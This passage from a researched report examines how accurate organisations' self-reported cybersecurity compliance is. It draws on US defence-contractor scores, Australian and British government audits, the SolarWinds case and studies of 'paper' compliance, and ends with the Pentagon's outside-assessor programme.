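For worsening security to explain the drop from 104 to −142 over 18 months, the company would have had to abandon about 80 working safeguards. The US Department of Justice alleged that MORSECORP knew it was not complying. The company did not admit knowing in January 2021 that 104 was wrong, but it did admit leaving that score in the database for almost 11 months after the consultant had corrected it. It replaced the score in June 2023, three months after the government had served it with a subpoena.

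The new entry was 57. The company raised it to 82 in October 2023 and to 110 in May 2024. All three scores came from a third party. A Pentagon official comparing the January 2021 and May 2024 entries would have seen a six-point improvement, but the outsiders' scores imply an improvement of 252 points.

We know about this case because a whistleblower sued. The whistleblower received $851,000 of the $4.6 million settlement. Whistleblowers and prosecutors look for scores that are badly wrong, so the MORSECORP case shows how far a self-assessed score can be from the truth but is very weak evidence of how often scores are that wrong.

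### What inspectors found at other contractors

The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General, has examined contractors that nobody had accused of fraud. For its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019), auditors started with 12,075 contractors that had contracts worth at least $1 million and chose 26 without statistical sampling. They dropped 17 because the contract had expired, the contractor held no sensitive information, or it kept the information on government systems. To the remaining nine, they added one contractor they had visited for an earlier audit.

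The auditors found deficiencies at all nine contractors, including missing multi-factor login, weak passwords, unfixed known flaws, and poor protection of data on removable drives. If the nine had been a random sample, we could be 95% confident that no more than about 28% of such contractors were free of deficiencies. They were not a random sample, so this is only a rough guide.

The audit came before the SPRS score, so there were no self-ratings to compare with the findings. It tested something weaker, whether contractors complied with a contract clause they had agreed to. The Pentagon treated this kind of clause as evidence of CSF adoption. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that contracting offices had no process for verifying compliance with the clause and did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information.

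Three years later, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) assessed ten academic and research contractors and found somewhat better results. Five did not control the use of removable drives. Four failed to enforce multi-factor login or strong passwords, and four left inactive accounts open. Three were slow to find and fix vulnerabilities, two did not encrypt workstation hard drives, and two had gaps in physical security. One did not monitor its network traffic or scan for viruses, and one had no incident response plan.

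This comes to 22 failures out of a possible 80 (eight checks at ten contractors), or a little over a quarter. At most half of the contractors failed any one check. The contractors had therefore done most of what the auditors looked for, although their contracts required all of it. MORSECORP was much further from compliance than a typical contractor in this group. The new scoring rule did not apply to the contracts that the auditors reviewed, so this audit, too, measures broken promises rather than false scores.

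### Rising scores and falling confidence

In May 2026 Merrill Research surveyed 302 US defence contractors for CyberSheath, which sells security and compliance services to such contractors and therefore gains if they worry about their scores. Poireault (2026) reports in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* that the mean SPRS score was +51, up from +33 a year earlier. The share of respondents who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026.

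A mean of +51 corresponds to a loss of 59 points, or about a fifth of the total. Before 2025, the survey's average had always been negative. Whatever is wrong with these scores, many contractors are evidently willing to report that they fall short.

It is harder to explain why confidence fell while scores rose. Respondents answered in May 2026, when they still expected outside assessors to begin work in November. The Pentagon did not suspend its plan for compulsory assessments until July. Preparing for an assessment may have taught contractors how strict the requirements are. If so, the 65% who were confident in 2026 may have had better grounds than the 94% in 2024. Less charitably, some contractors may have raised their scores to protect their business, knowing that the evidence was thin. In the survey, 52% feared losing contracts because of non-compliance.

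We cannot tell from the survey which explanation is right, or whether the 18-point rise reflects better security, because nobody checked the scores. Confidence in a score is a poor substitute for checking it, since a company can be sure of a score it worked out wrongly.

Outsiders do rate federal agencies on a scale built around the CSF. The law requires each agency's inspector general, or an independent external auditor, to evaluate its information security every year. The evaluators use five maturity levels, from Ad Hoc to Optimized, and group their questions under the CSF's functions. The Treasury OIG's *FY26 Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council FISMA Evaluation Report* (2026), for example, describes an evaluation of a small federal council for the year to March 2026 by an accounting firm that the Treasury's inspector general hired.

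These evaluations show that an outsider can apply a maturity scale to an organisation that uses the CSF. But the law does not require the agency to rate itself on the same five levels first, so an evaluation can show that an agency's security is weak without showing whether its managers had thought it was strong.

### Australia's audits of individual claims

Australian auditors have checked organisations' specific claims against the settings on their computers. Since 2013 the Australian government has required its departments and agencies to carry out four security measures, called the Top Four, and to assess themselves every year. They must let only approved programs run, install security updates for applications, install security updates for operating systems, and restrict administrator accounts.

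In 2018 the Australian National Audit Office tested the self-assessments of the Treasury, the National Archives and Geoscience Australia, a scientific agency. It chose them for the character and sensitivity of the information they hold. It compared what they had reported in July 2017 with what its auditors found by March 2018.

The National Archives had claimed all four measures but had carried out only two. It fell short on controlling which programs could run and on keeping its operating systems up to date. The Treasury had claimed three measures and admitted it had not finished the fourth on its servers. It completed that work in February 2018, and the auditors then confirmed all four. Geoscience Australia had reported that it did not comply, and the auditors found that it met none of the four requirements.

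Two of the three organisations had therefore reported accurately, but neither case is quite as reassuring as it looks. The Treasury could not produce the evidence and analysis behind its self-assessment, so nobody could have verified it from the department's own records. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's electronic intelligence agency, had assessed Geoscience Australia in July 2016 and told it that it did not comply. That may be a large part of why Geoscience Australia's self-assessment a year later was accurate.

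Across the whole government, 60.2% of these organisations reported in 2016–17 that they complied with the Top Four. In three earlier audits, the Australian National Audit Office had found that 8 of the 11 organisations it examined did not. If 60.2% had complied, a random sample of 11 would include three or fewer compliant organisations only about 3% of the time. But the auditors may have picked organisations with greater risks, and some of the audits were several years old, so the difference between the two figures does not measure the rate of false reporting.

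The government then replaced its yes-or-no reports with a scale of four maturity levels: Ad hoc, Developing, Managing and Embedded. These resemble the CSF's tiers, but they depend on how fully an organisation has carried out the required measures. The Australian National Audit Office's *Cyber Security Strategies of Non-Corporate Commonwealth Entities* (2021) examined seven organisations, chosen to cover the three lower levels because only two in the whole government had claimed the highest. Three of the seven had reported fully implementing at least one of the Top Four, and the auditors tested those claims.

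| Measure | Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet | Attorney-General's Department | Future Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application control | Full: confirmed | Substantial | Substantial |
| Updates for applications | Full: confirmed | Substantial | Substantial |
| Updates for operating systems | Full: confirmed | Full: **not confirmed** | Full: confirmed |
| Administrator accounts | Full: **not confirmed** | Full: confirmed | Full: confirmed |

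Six of the eight claims of full implementation were correct. Full implementation was a demanding standard. For example, an organisation had to fix an extreme-risk flaw within 48 hours of the vendor releasing an update. An organisation could fall short of the standard and still be doing a reasonable job.

The overall ratings were less accurate than the individual claims. Two departments in the sample rated themselves Managing, which requires full implementation of all four measures, and both ratings were too high. The Attorney-General's Department, which administered the framework, had put two of the measures at Substantial in its own answers. It should have reported Developing, and it learned of the mistake only when the auditors pointed it out. At the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, one of the four claims behind the rating was wrong.

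The two audits covered 15 claims of compliance or full implementation, seven in 2018 and eight in 2021, and four of them (27%) were wrong. If these claims were a random sample, the true error rate could be from about 11% to 52%. The uncertainty is greater than this range suggests, because all 15 claims came from five organisations and one careless security team can produce several errors. In 2021 the auditors also checked accuracy only where an organisation had claimed full implementation, so they could not have found scores that were too low.

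The auditors did find organisations that assessed themselves well. The Australian National Audit Office's *Cyber Security*, a guide for officials based on audits from 2019 to 2023, describes how the Australian Taxation Office regularly assesses its own controls with a defined method and quality checks. Voluntary adoption can also go together with real security. The Reserve Bank and ASC, a state-owned submarine company, were not obliged to follow the government's security policy but chose to adopt its measures. Where they could not apply a measure, they assessed the risk and used another safeguard, and the auditors found that these substitutes worked.

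However, the same guide reports that organisations had overstated their maturity levels to the Attorney-General's Department. The government now seems to accept that the problem is general. It planned to pilot checks on the self-assessments for 2024–25 to counter what an official report called the "optimism bias commonly associated with self-assessment", as quoted in IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*.

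### Two ratings for the same British systems

Britain relied on self-assessment until 2023. From 2018, government departments reported every year whether they met a set of minimum security standards, and no internal or external reviewers validated their answers. The Cabinet Office's Government Security Group used these reports to estimate that 25% of government organisations met the standards in 2022. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) describes the data behind this estimate as "limited and subjective".

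In April 2023 the group launched GovAssure, which produces two ratings of each system. A department identifies the computer systems that support its essential services and agrees with the group which to assess. It then rates each one against a framework from the National Cyber Security Centre and collects evidence for the rating. An independent assessor reviews the rating and evidence and writes a report. The department then agrees a plan for improvement.

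In the first year, 35 organisations rated 72 systems, and independent assessors reviewed 58 of them. The 58 included every system that supported critical national infrastructure or belonged to a lead department, which is one responsible for other public bodies. According to Britain's National Audit Office, the results showed that departments had "largely overestimated their level of cyber resilience", especially those with less mature security. Several basic controls were weak across government, including tracking equipment and software, monitoring systems for attacks, and planning how to respond to attacks.

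Officials discussed the results with members of Parliament in March 2025, and the transcript is in the Public Accounts Committee's *Government Cyber Resilience* (2025). Vincent Devine, the government's chief security officer, said that "we were probably unrealistic in relying on self-assessment". He recalled that officials had expected the new results to differ somewhat from the old self-assessments, but probably not by so much. They also had not expected departments' own ratings under GovAssure to differ so much from the assessors' ratings.

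The second of these surprises is much better evidence than the first. Departments did worse in 2024 than they had reported in 2022 partly because GovAssure set a higher standard. Bella Powell, the government's cyber director, told the committee that the old standard had required a much lower level of resilience. But a change in the standard cannot explain why a department and its assessor disagreed, because they rated the same system against the same framework within months of each other.

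Departments also knew which systems an assessor would review. A manager gains little by exaggerating to someone about to read the evidence, unless the assessor misses something. This suggests that many of the overestimates were honest mistakes. Self-assessments that nobody will check are probably even less accurate, because they are open to deliberate exaggeration as well as the same mistakes.

Powell added that organisations with higher scores from the assessors were also better at assessing themselves. This makes sense because a department without a full list of its equipment cannot know how much of it lacks security updates. However, some of the pattern would appear even if every department were an equally good judge, because the higher the assessor's score for a system, the less its owner could have overstated it.

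Whatever the cause, the pattern makes self-ratings less useful for deciding where help should go. Suppose two departments rate their systems 60 and 85 out of 100, but assessors give those systems 30 and 80. The self-ratings rank the systems correctly but shrink the gap between them from 50 points to 25. A minister who saw only the self-ratings would know which system was weaker but would badly underestimate how much help it needed.

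Neither the National Audit Office nor the officials gave the two ratings for each system or the average difference between them, so we know the direction of the error and that it surprised the people in charge, but not its size. The assessors' ratings are also imperfect, because they were based on evidence that the departments had collected, and a department could hardly have supplied evidence of a weakness it did not know about.

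The 72 systems were not a random sample. Departments proposed systems that they considered critical, and most departments assessed between one and three. The Government Security Group had never tried to count how many critical systems existed. Powell said that her team had helped select systems representative of each organisation. But the scheme left out "legacy" systems, old technology still in use and often hard to secure, because many of the recommended controls would not apply to them. By January 2025 officials had identified 319 legacy systems and judged almost a quarter to be at high risk. Errors in self-assessment may be most dangerous for these systems, but Civil Service World's *Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn* reported that the government's understanding of them still depends on departments' assessments of themselves.

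Departments had submitted about 100 assessments in GovAssure's second year by the time of the hearing, and a third year was under way by December 2025, according to *Cybersecurity*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Murray, 2025).

### Would a vaguer rating be more accurate?

None of these scales is part of the CSF. Governments imposed most of them, whereas most companies that use the CSF do so voluntarily. Compulsion could make self-assessments more or less accurate, since a contractor might inflate its score to avoid losing business or score itself carefully because it expects an audit. The CSF's tiers are also much less specific than most of the items on these scales.

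Less specific ratings could plausibly be more accurate. A long checklist gives an organisation many chances to be wrong, and one that has done 90% of the work may be tempted to answer yes if the only alternative is no. A broad scale lets it report partial progress without embarrassment. Australia's experience gives this some support. In 2016–17, when organisations could report only compliance or non-compliance, 60.2% said that they complied. In 2018–19, after the government had introduced the four maturity levels, only 28% claimed to have fully implemented the policy. That is close to the 24% that had passed the Australian National Audit Office's tests of the Top Four since 2014.

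The comparison is not exact, because the new policy covered somewhat more than the Top Four and auditors had by then publicly criticised several departments. More importantly, an organisation could claim full implementation under the new levels only if it met concrete conditions, such as the 48-hour limit for urgent updates. It probably helped that organisations could admit to partial progress on a scale with fixed criteria. In the 2018 audit, the Australian National Audit Office had warned about a different maturity model, whose levels described measures as "partly", "mostly" or "fully" aligned with their intent. The criteria for those levels did not match the government's own security manual, and the auditors thought that organisations using the model could unintentionally overstate their compliance.

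People can disagree even about whether a contractor has met a specific requirement. In the 2022 audit of research contractors, the Pentagon's research office insisted that one contractor had met the requirements for encrypting workstations and protecting removable drives. The contractor relied on physical security, and the DoD Office of Inspector General replied that this did too little to reduce the threat from insiders. These two offices of the same department would find it even harder to agree on whether the contractor's approach to risk is Repeatable.

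A broad rating also combines the errors of the judgements it is based on. If each of four claims has a 73% chance of being right, as in the two Australian audits, and errors are independent, all four will be right only about 29% of the time (calculated from the unrounded rate). The true figure is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in the same organisations. But the example shows how both of the Managing ratings in the 2021 audit could be wrong when six of the eight claims were right. Tier 3 of the CSF also requires several conditions to be met at once.

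The British evidence is the most relevant to the CSF because GovAssure's framework, like the CSF's Core, describes outcomes instead of prescribing particular safeguards. According to Powell, the earlier British standard was much more prescriptive. Departments assessing themselves against the outcomes still gave themselves ratings that were too high, even though they had to collect evidence and a reviewer would check their assessments.

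The medical billing firm described earlier could check a log to see whether it had restored a backup in the past three months. But whether it is at Tier 3 depends on how many lapses its directors will overlook, and they may not know about most of them. We should therefore expect a CSF tier that a firm shows to a customer or regulator to be less accurate than an SPRS score, and too high more often than too low. A firm that keeps its rating private can still make the same honest mistakes as the British departments.

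Such a rating would also be harder to disprove. The consultant could calculate MORSECORP's score of −142 because the Pentagon had set the number of points lost for each missing control. NIST has set no comparable rules for the tiers, so a firm can always say that it meets its own version of Tier 3. The absence of scandals over false CSF tiers is therefore not evidence that firms choose them accurately.

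## How compliance comes to exist only on paper

Compliance can come to exist only on paper even when nobody intends to deceive. Customers and regulators who want to know whether an organisation has adopted a framework can easily read a policy or a score, but they would need access and expertise to find out how its staff work. Changing how staff work also takes the most effort, so an organisation can get much of the credit for adopting a framework with a small part of the effort.

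*When Do IT Security Investments Matter* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) traces this idea to organisational theory of the 1970s, which holds that organisations adopt practices partly to look legitimate to the people they depend on. They may then keep a new practice separate from their core work to avoid disruption. In the University of Alberta's *Integrating IT security into corporate culture is hard to do well* (2018), Block compares such organisations to people who buy an alarm system for the sticker and never turn it on.

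### Rating the document

Suppose a customer asks the medical billing firm from the earlier example how it protects its backups. The firm writes a backup policy and a director signs it. The customer's reviewer checks that the policy exists and is less than a year old, and records the answer as satisfactory. The next year, the firm changes the date on the policy. Although no one has lied, the firm still hasn't tried to restore a backup.

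A US federal programme paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic health records. To qualify, they had to attest that they were making "meaningful use" of the records, which included protecting them. *Protect Electronic Health Information*, a guide for doctors by the software vendor SOAPware, reproduces the security measure. The single "yes" required of doctors covered both a document, the security risk analysis they had conducted or reviewed, and the work that should follow from it: installing updates as necessary and correcting the deficiencies they had identified.

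In at least one case, the government alleged that even the document was missing. Coffey Health System, a 25-bed hospital in Kansas, paid $250,000 to settle allegations that it had falsely attested to doing the security analysis in 2012 and 2013, as Eddy reports in *Kansas hospital pays $250K to settle charges*. A settlement is not a finding that the allegations were true, but the case shows that a hospital could give the same answer on the form whether it had done a thorough analysis, a poor one or none.

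Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, tested whether hospitals that attested became safer. They matched hospitals that attested to the programme's first stage with similar hospitals that did not, and compared how breaches changed in the two groups. For example, if breaches fell from 30 to 20 per thousand hospitals among those that attested and from 30 to 26 among those that did not, the estimated effect of attestation would be a reduction of 6 per thousand. This method removes trends that affect all hospitals, but matching can only account for differences that somebody has recorded.

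Kwon and Johnson found that attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by the hospitals' own staff rose at first and fell later. They found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders.

The result for outsiders is consistent with hospitals tidying up their defences before filling in the form and then giving them little further attention. The result for accidents looks more like real learning. Staff may have made mistakes with unfamiliar systems until they got used to them, or the hospitals may have started noticing accidents they used to miss. Either way, attestation was more than paperwork for at least some of these hospitals, but the form did not show which ones.

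### A score for a system that may not have existed

An organisation can also meet a standard on paper by choosing what the rating covers. The billing firm would do this if it left its old server out of its profile. The US government accused Georgia Tech, a public university in Atlanta, of going further and scoring a system that did not exist.

Georgia Tech does research for the Pentagon, so it had to report an SPRS score. In December 2020 it reported 98 out of 110 for its campus. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in *United States Files Suit Against Georgia Institute of Technology* that the university did not have a campus-wide IT system and never could have had one. It also alleged that Georgia Tech had scored a "fictitious" environment, and that the 98 described none of the real systems that handled sensitive information under the university's contracts.

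A large university has many laboratories with their own computers, and scoring each system separately takes a lot of work. The Pentagon required a score before it would award most contracts. If the allegation was right, somebody could have calculated the score of a hypothetical campus system that followed the university's policies, and entered that. Such a score may summarize the policies fairly, but it contains no information about any laboratory's computers.

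The Georgia Tech case centred on one laboratory, which allegedly had no security plan until several years into its contracts. Crowell & Moring's *From Yellow Jackets to Red Flags* reports that the two whistleblowers were former members of the university's cybersecurity staff. The MORSECORP whistleblower was the company's head of security, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ's Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*. It makes sense that the whistleblowers in both cases came from security, since security staff are among the few people who see both the reported score and the computers it covers.

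Georgia Tech denied the allegations. In October 2024 it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the security rules did not apply to its contracts (Mondaq, *Georgia Tech Settles Cybersecurity Whistleblower Suit for $875K*). If the court had agreed, the university could have won without anyone deciding whether the score described a real system.

No court decided that question. The university's research arm agreed to pay $875,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Tech settles federal lawsuit after alleged cybersecurity violations* (2025), the university said that the government had "mischaracterized our commitment to cybersecurity" and that it had settled without admitting liability. The two contracts were worth about $31.2 million, and Mondaq puts the university's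 potential exposure at more than $90 million. The government accepted less than 1% of what it might have won, which could mean that it doubted its case.

### SolarWinds and the claim to follow the CSF

The best-known legal dispute over a public claim to follow the CSF involved SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks. In 2020 attackers, whom the US government identified as Russian, hid malicious code in one of its products. Nearly 18,000 customers downloaded the compromised product, and the attackers used the code against about 100 of them.

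In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what public companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown. Part of the case concerned the "Security Statement", a page for customers on the company's website. In it, SolarWinds said that it "follows the NIST Cybersecurity Framework", developed its software securely, monitored its networks, enforced strong passwords and limited employees' access to sensitive systems.

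The SEC alleged that people inside the company knew its security was weaker than it claimed. According to the complaint, a 2018 presentation by Brown said that the current state of security "leaves us in a very vulnerable state for our critical assets", and another in 2019 described access to critical systems as inappropriate. The complaint also described a 2019 internal review against 325 controls from a separate, more detailed NIST catalogue. The review found a programme or practice in place for 21 controls (6%) and none for 198 (61%).

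SolarWinds rejected this account in its *Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint* (2024). The company argued that the SEC had taken snippets of documents out of context, and that the same documents showed SolarWinds doing "exactly the things the SEC says it did not do". It also argued that the alleged scheme made no sense, because Brown was not an executive when the page went up and had nothing to gain from lying, and because SolarWinds was more than a year away from selling shares to the public.

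Even if the SEC described the documents accurately, the sentence about the CSF may not have been false. A company can "follow" the CSF by writing its profiles and working on a long list of gaps, as NIST recommends, and still have poor security. But a customer who reads the sentence on a web page will probably take it to mean that the company's security is good. AI developers and their critics similarly disagree about what the developers' own rules require.

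A company can arrive at such a claim gradually. Its security team assesses part of the business and finds some strengths and many gaps. The sales staff need something to send to customers who ask about security, so somebody writes a short statement that leaves out the gaps. Later assessments go to managers, and the statement stays on the website. Each person may believe that what they wrote was accurate, and nobody has the job of comparing the statement with the assessments.

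In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the SEC's case, including the claims about the company's warnings to investors, its first disclosure of the attack and its internal controls. He also dismissed the claims about its blog posts, press releases and podcasts, because he considered those too general for an investor to rely on. He allowed the fraud claims about the Security Statement to proceed. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024), the claims about every challenged part of the statement survived, including the sentence about the CSF, but the judge analysed only the parts about passwords and access.

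At this stage of a case, a judge has to assume that the alleged facts are true, so he did not find that SolarWinds had lied. His choice to analyse passwords and access is also telling, because a company either enforces its password rules or it doesn't, whereas saying that it "follows" a framework could mean almost anything. A cautious lawyer might conclude from the ruling that companies should publish vaguer statements, which would make paper compliance even harder to detect.

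The case ended without a trial on whether the statement was true. In April 2025, SolarWinds asked the judge to rule in its favour, saying the suit had become "a face-saving exercise", as Law360 reported. The two sides told the court in July that they had settled in principle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). On 20 November 2025, the SEC permanently dropped the case. In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the agency said only that it was exercising its discretion and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. SolarWinds called the outcome a "welcome vindication", as quoted in The Record's *SEC voluntarily dismisses SolarWinds lawsuit*.

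### Joining for the reputation

Some organisations join a voluntary scheme mainly because membership looks good, and the chemical industry is the classic example. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. The main American trade association responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, a programme that committed its members to codes of practice on pollution, safety and dealing with their neighbours. For more than a decade, the programme did not require outsiders to certify that members followed the codes.

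*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies and found that members were improving more slowly. A company with a bad record has more to gain from a respected label, and it can hide among better companies that carry it. The paper concluded that an industry has difficulty regulating itself without explicit sanctions.

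Dirtier companies may have been more likely to join, which could make a raw comparison misleading. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this using data from 1988 to 2001, and still estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. In separate work, however, they found that members had fewer accidents. Members may have followed the codes where it was in their own interest, since a company suffers much of the damage from an explosion at its own plant, while most of the harm from its emissions falls on its neighbours.

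The industry later made outside certification compulsory, so these results apply only to the self-policed version of the programme. Inspection may encourage real compliance. Angst and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Levin, which found that American hospitals were more likely to adopt quality management in earnest if an accreditation body actively inspected them and enforced its rules.

### Looking for symbolic adoption in breach records

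Angst and colleagues tried to detect symbolic adoption statistically. Their sample grew from almost 4,000 American hospitals in 2005 to 5,882 in 2013, and they identified 938 breaches. They measured each hospital's security investment by counting technologies such as encryption, firewalls and fingerprint scanners.

Across all hospitals, more security technology went with more breaches. Angst and colleagues suspected that this average concealed two kinds of hospital, one that built security into its daily work and one that merely bought it. They had no direct measure of which was which. Instead they used a growth mixture model, a method that sorts cases into groups according to how something changes over time. In simplified form, the model gives each group its own version of this equation:

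log odds of a breach = *a* + *b* × technologies + (*c* + *d* × technologies) × years since 2005

Here *b* is the link between security technology and breaches in 2005, and *d* is the yearly change in that link. In the model, the likelihood of a breach stayed fairly flat after 2006 for one group of hospitals, which the researchers called substantive adopters, and climbed steeply for another, which they called symbolic adopters. By 2013 the estimated gap between the groups was about 38 percentage points for a hospital with average security investment.

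To support these labels, the researchers predicted in advance which hospitals would adopt symbolically, and six of their seven predictions held. Hospitals in the symbolic group were more likely to be small, old, for-profit and religious, to belong to small hospital systems, and to have fewer innovative technologies. The researchers also expected teaching hospitals to be in the symbolic group, but these were more often in the other one.

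The study is a standard reference on symbolic adoption in security, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody visited the hospitals to see whether staff used the technology. The researchers grouped hospitals by their breach records, so the conclusion that symbolic adopters have more breaches is partly circular. Small, old hospitals might also have more breaches because they have less money, even if they take security seriously.

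The published coefficients also do not show that security technology was worth more to substantive adopters.

| | Link in 2005 (*b*) | Change per year (*d*) | Implied link in 2013 (*b* + 8*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive group | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Symbolic group | −0.12 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

A positive number means that more technology went with more breaches. Angst and colleagues emphasise that this link grew faster in the symbolic group. But if the simplified equation is right, the link was still larger in the substantive group eight years later, though the estimates are too imprecise to be sure which group's was larger. The groups differ most clearly in their overall trend in breaches, which the model used to separate them.

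Symbolic adopters must also have been rare. Only 121 of the 5,882 hospitals (about 2%) had a breach in 2013. If symbolic adopters were 38 percentage points more likely to have a breach than the other group, they can't have made up much more than 5% of hospitals, or there would have been more breaches. When a hospital system had a breach, the researchers counted one for every hospital in it, so a few incidents at large systems could have affected the results considerably.

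Owning more security products was not associated with fewer breaches in either group, and the researchers got much the same result when they checked whether investment or breaches came first. This agrees with the evidence from insurers that how an organisation runs a control matters more than whether it has one.

### Can paperwork be a first step?

Defenders of voluntary frameworks can accept much of this and still argue that paperwork is a reasonable place to start. A framework gives engineers, managers and suppliers a common vocabulary. The directors of the billing firm may ignore an engineer who says that the backup script is unreliable, but if the engineer says that the firm falls short on a named outcome they chose as a target, they have to fix it or explain why not. Once a board has approved a target, it may also ask about progress every quarter, and staff may come to treat the policy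 as a description of their job.

A written commitment can also help insiders hold an organisation to its word. The whistleblowers at MORSECORP and Georgia Tech had a case because they could compare a score with the actual security of the computers. Without the score, they would have had only their opinion that security was bad.

Some evidence supports the idea of gradual change. In *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, Kwon and Johnson (2013) studied 243 hospitals, estimating simultaneously how compliance affects breaches and how breaches affect compliance. Compliance significantly improved actual security in hospitals with less mature security operations but made no difference in mature ones. An organisation that has never listed its computers can learn a lot from a rule that requires a list, while one that already has a good list learns nothing.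 However, the study relied on hospitals' perceptions of their own compliance, which may be wrong.

The later fall in accidental breaches among hospitals that attested to meaningful use suggests the same thing. So does the progress that water utilities reported in the EPA's programme, although they had expert help and graded themselves.

Honest self-assessment also needs some protection. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that when the SEC sued SolarWinds, security chiefs feared it would "weaponize" candid internal assessments. If an employee's frank slide about weaknesses can become evidence of fraud, the next employee may not write one, and the company loses the part of the process most likely to lead to improvement. But complete protection would let companies publish claims their own staff know to be false. It seems better to protect the internal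 record and hold companies responsible for what they tell outsiders.

The first-step argument can excuse any amount of paperwork for any length of time. At the start, an organisation that will improve and one that never will may have identical documents. Angst and colleagues cannot help to tell them apart, because their model keeps each hospital in the same group for all nine years and so would not identify one that began symbolically and later became serious.

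Better evidence would come from checking the same organisations' practice repeatedly over several years. At the billing firm, for example, an outsider could look at the log of restore tests a year after the directors set their target. If the firm is making progress, the log should contain some failures, followed by repairs and new tests. An empty log would mean that the policy had changed nothing, and uniformly perfect results would deserve a closer look. The outsider could also ask how much money and staff time the firm had spent on each gap, and whether it had ever lowered its own rating or turned down profitable work because of what it found. Paperwork alone rarely requires an organisation to give anything up, so decisions that did require this are the most convincing sign that a framework has affected its behaviour.

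The outsider should not expect fewer breaches straight away. Among hospitals in the substantive group, the likelihood of a breach rose for a year before it levelled off, and an organisation that monitors its systems better will discover breaches it would once have missed. Practices should change before breach rates fall. If the billing firm has missed its restore-test deadline three years in a row, and each year has written a new one into its profile, its directors can no longer reasonably call the profile a first step.

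## What happened when governments added outside security assessors

Through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon tried to have outside assessors check whether tens of thousands of defence contractors had the security they claimed. But in July 2026, four months before private assessments were due to become a general requirement, the Pentagon suspended them.

### Three levels of assessment

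The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that established the programme, traces it to a 2019 decision to move away from "self-attestation". Until then the department had mostly taken contractors' word that they met NIST's 110 requirements. By October 2024 its own assessors had checked 357 organisations, in an industry of about 200,000 companies. According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), the Pentagon started CMMC in response to its inspector general's 2019 audit, which found contractors neglecting the requirements.

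The programme has three levels.

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or, for more sensitive defence information, a private assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | The same 110 and 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

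At every level the contractor must also affirm each year that it still complies.

Despite the programme's name, these levels reflect the information involved in a contract, not the contractor's maturity. Pentagon officials set the level for each contract, so a contractor can't choose it as a CSF user can choose its tier. The contractor either meets the requirements or fails. At Level 2, however, a company can pass conditionally with 80% of the maximum score (88 out of 110) if its remaining gaps are of a permitted kind. It then has 180 days to close them, and a second assessment must confirm that it did. MORSECORP's self-reported score would have been high enough for a conditional pass, but the score its consultant calculated would not.

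The Pentagon planned to introduce the levels in phases. Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 and relied on self-assessments. Phase 2 would have brought in private assessors for Level 2 a year later. Level 3 was to follow in 2027 and full coverage in 2028.

### Who checked the assessors?

The Pentagon left the authorisation of private assessors largely to a non-profit called the Cyber AB, under a contract with no payment. A firm that wants to assess contractors must satisfy 12 conditions. It must pass background checks, carry insurance, sign a code of conduct and have certified assessors, and government assessors must find that it meets the 110 requirements itself.

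The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025) examined the files of 11 of the 48 firms that the Cyber AB had authorised by September 2023. Two files lacked the signed agreement and code of conduct. In four cases, nobody had verified that the head of quality control was certified. The Cyber AB had not adequately verified that any of the 11 firms employed the required specialists. Where a firm said that they were on its staff, the Cyber AB asked for their business email addresses and accepted them as employees if the format matched the firm's other addresses, although people can leave a company and keep a working address.

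These failures to check don't prove that any assessor was incompetent, though one who accepted an email address as proof that a contractor had a security team would be doing a poor job. The Cyber AB's chief executive thought the missing documents might have been lost in a move to a new computer system. The Cyber AB has since told the Pentagon that it holds signed agreements from every authorised firm, and officials promised to reauthorise every firm before it began assessments under the current rules.

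The Pentagon's chief information officer had no process for checking whether authorised firms met all 12 conditions. Officials planned to rely on an international standard for accreditation bodies, but the Cyber AB did not have to meet that standard until December 2026 at the earliest.

The auditors also watched government assessors examine three candidate firms, and agreed with them on 328 of 330 judgements. Both disagreements concerned a requirement to disable accounts after a set period of inactivity. One candidate had not set a period, which the assessors accepted because the firm had only two employees. Another had a rule for individual accounts but none for shared accounts. A candidate fails if it misses any requirement, so the auditors concluded that two of the three should have failed. The agency that employs the assessors conceded the first case but disputed the second, because the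 candidate's cloud system did not allow shared accounts.

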